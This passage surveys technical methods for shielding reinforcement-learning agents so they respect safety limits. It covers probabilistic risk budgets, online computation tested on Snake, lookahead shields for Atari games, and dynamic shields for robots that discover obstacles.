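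*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows with a small counterexample that shields of this kind do not guarantee any overall level of safety. It also proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already meets that limit.

In an example like the one in their proof, a coin toss sends a robot left or right, and on each side it can take a safe road or one that certainly ends in a crash. The permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the bad road on only one side is acceptable, but one that takes it on both sides always crashes. When the robot is on the left, the shield has no record of what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield allows the bad road on both sides, it permits the policy that always crashes, but if it blocks that road on either side, it interferes with an acceptable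 policy. A classical shield avoids this problem because its permitted risk is zero, so what the agent would have done elsewhere doesn't matter.

Heck and colleagues examine several compromises. A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have behaved as dangerously as possible on the other side, so it blocks both bad roads. In their experiments, such shields allowed the same actions as classical ones. An optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour elsewhere, so it would allow both. A third kind starts from recorded behaviour and permits more and more of it, as long as the total risk stays within the limit. It is safe and much more permissive, but building it can require many recorded histories.

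### A risk budget instead of a horizon

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the coin-toss problem by making the agent commit in advance. They add a number to each state, the "safety level", which is the highest probability of a future violation that the agent may still incur. It starts at the overall limit $p$. With every action, the agent also chooses the safety level for each possible next state $s'$, subject to two rules:

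$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; q(s') \le q(s) \qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s') \ge \beta(s')$$

Here $q$ is the safety level and $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from $s'$. The first rule keeps the agent from taking on more risk on average than it is still allowed. The second ensures that it can stay within the new level. The agent may also choose at random between actions, in which case the first rule applies to the average over its choices.

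Before the coin toss, for example, the agent has a safety level of 50%. It can assign 100% to either side and 0% to the other, which permits the bad road only on the side with 100%, but it can't assign 100% to both.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, over any number of steps, is then at most $p$, both during and after training. The guarantee requires exact transition probabilities for everything relevant to safety, whereas a classical shield needs only a list of possible transitions.

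The program also has to compute $\beta$ for every state of the safety model, so this method loses the main computational advantage of a short lookahead. The usual calculation starts from zero and approaches the true risk from below, so stopping it early would underestimate the risk and invalidate the guarantee. The researchers therefore used interval iteration, which approaches the true risk from both above and below.

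The largest test was a Pac-Man game with one ghost, slightly more than 100,000 states in the safety model and a 1% limit on risk. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training, as it did in all the smaller tests. It learned more slowly than an unshielded agent, especially when it had to find a long route around a field of lava. Two standard methods that use constraints instead of shields also seemed to learn the limits, but neither obtained a high reward in every test.

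### Computing between decisions

Online shielding moves the calculation by Jansen and colleagues to run time. It suits agents that make decisions only occasionally. For instance, a robot driving along a corridor doesn't have to choose a direction until the next crossing. When the robot enters the corridor, the program builds a small model of everything that could happen up to the crossing and for $h$ steps beyond it. The program then computes the risk of each available direction, averaged over where the other agents may be when the robot reaches the crossing, so the shield can use the results as soon as it arrives. If another agent makes a decision in the meantime, the program can update the risks.

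The developers tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake has to avoid hitting itself and its opponent. They measured 200 shield computations for each horizon on a computer with 16 GB of memory:

| Steps considered | Computation time |
|---|---|
| up to 17 | less than 1 second in every case |
| 20 | less than 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| nearly 30 | more than 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

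Computation time grew exponentially with the horizon but only slightly with the length of the snakes. Longer snakes have far more possible positions, but a search from the current position never has to list most of them. Computing the answers in advance with a horizon near 30 would take days, because there are thousands of decision states and each takes more than 10 seconds.

With a 15-step horizon, the shielded snake never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent trained without a shield. The shield's guarantee is weaker than these results suggest, because it covers only the risk within the horizon and depends on a probabilistic model of the opponent.

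Computation time has no upper bound, so the agent can reach the crossing before the shield finishes computing. The developers therefore recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait or has another safe option. A warehouse robot can usually pause at a crossing, but a car on a motorway can't. If the agent has to decide at every step, the program has almost no time to compute between decisions, and the models it has to analyse also become much larger.

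In further experiments with deep Q-learning, agents trained with a shield mostly caused more collisions once it was removed than agents trained without one. Penalizing every blocked action during training didn't close the gap. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, so its computations have to be fast enough in deployment too.

Run-time computation is also useful when the number of possible inputs is very large. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) receives a set of plausible states from a camera system. With 20 possible states there are about a million such sets, but a run-time shield only has to handle the ones the camera system outputs.

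### Looking ahead in Atari games

Some environments have no model that an engineer could give to a synthesis tool. The rules of an Atari game, for example, are hidden in the program code. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig et al., 2021) uses the game emulator as the model. Before each action, the shield runs every sequence of actions up to a fixed length from the current state. It then picks the action that the agent rates highest among those that lead to no violation in any of these sequences. The safety guarantee covers only the steps within that fixed length.

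Six trained agents were tested without a shield on 42 safety properties written for 31 games. All six agents violated 24 of the properties, and only four properties held for every agent. Many of the violations were easy to avoid. In the game *Assault*, the player loses a life if the gun overheats, which the agent can always prevent by not firing just before that point.

The full version of *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* calls a property "shallow" if a safe strategy still exists at most 10 frames before any violation. A lookahead of three steps was enough to make all agents satisfy the shallow properties. The shield also prevented violations of some harder properties that most runs had already satisfied without it.

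An Atari controller has 18 possible actions, so there are 5,832 possible sequences of three steps, and each further step multiplies the number by 18. In *Bowling*, when a ball misses all the pins, the miss happens hundreds of frames after the throw. Looking ahead even 25 decisions would mean trying about $10^{31}$ sequences.

*Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) avoids such long searches by learning from experience a model of the game, which the shield uses to simulate a few steps ahead, and an estimate of the harm that may follow after those steps. The estimate extends the lookahead without longer simulations, but the guarantee is only approximate because both the model and the estimate may be wrong.

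### Safety rules that change at run time

A robot exploring an unknown building discovers obstacles as it goes, and each one adds a safety rule that a shield computed earlier does not enforce. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) divide the area visible to such a robot into a grid. Their coarsest grid has 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle, so a separate shield for every arrangement would require $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$, syntheses. Computing a new shield from scratch at each step would avoid computing them all in advance, but the robot would have to wait longer.

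To build their dynamic shield, the program first computes one shield for each cell in advance, assuming an obstacle there and nowhere else in the visible area. At run time, it takes the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave a state with no actions. For example, one obstacle may rule out turning left and another turning right. The program therefore runs the safety-game loop once more, counting such states as unsafe.

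The result is the same maximally permissive shield that a fresh computation would produce. Each single-obstacle shield forbids only actions that are unsafe with that obstacle present, and adding more obstacles can't make those actions safe. The final loop is faster than a full synthesis because it can skip actions that the stored shields already rule out.

The robot also has to remain safe when its view changes at the next step. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, and allow an action only if the robot can then stay inside the currently visible area forever. Like the requirement to come to a standstill in model predictive shielding, this restriction guarantees safety despite the limited view, provided that the model of the robot is correct and the obstacles don't move.

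On a computer with 32 GB of memory, the preparation took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. The experiments covered 70 random navigation problems on each of three grids. Updating the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average, and was up to five times faster than recomputing it from scratch. No collisions occurred, but the robot sometimes got stuck.

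These update times are still too long for the robot in the experiment, whose model assumes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. An update that takes 2 seconds would span 20 decisions. Using the shield on a real robot would require faster updates or a longer time step. With a longer step, the robot travels further between decisions, so the shield has to keep it further from obstacles.
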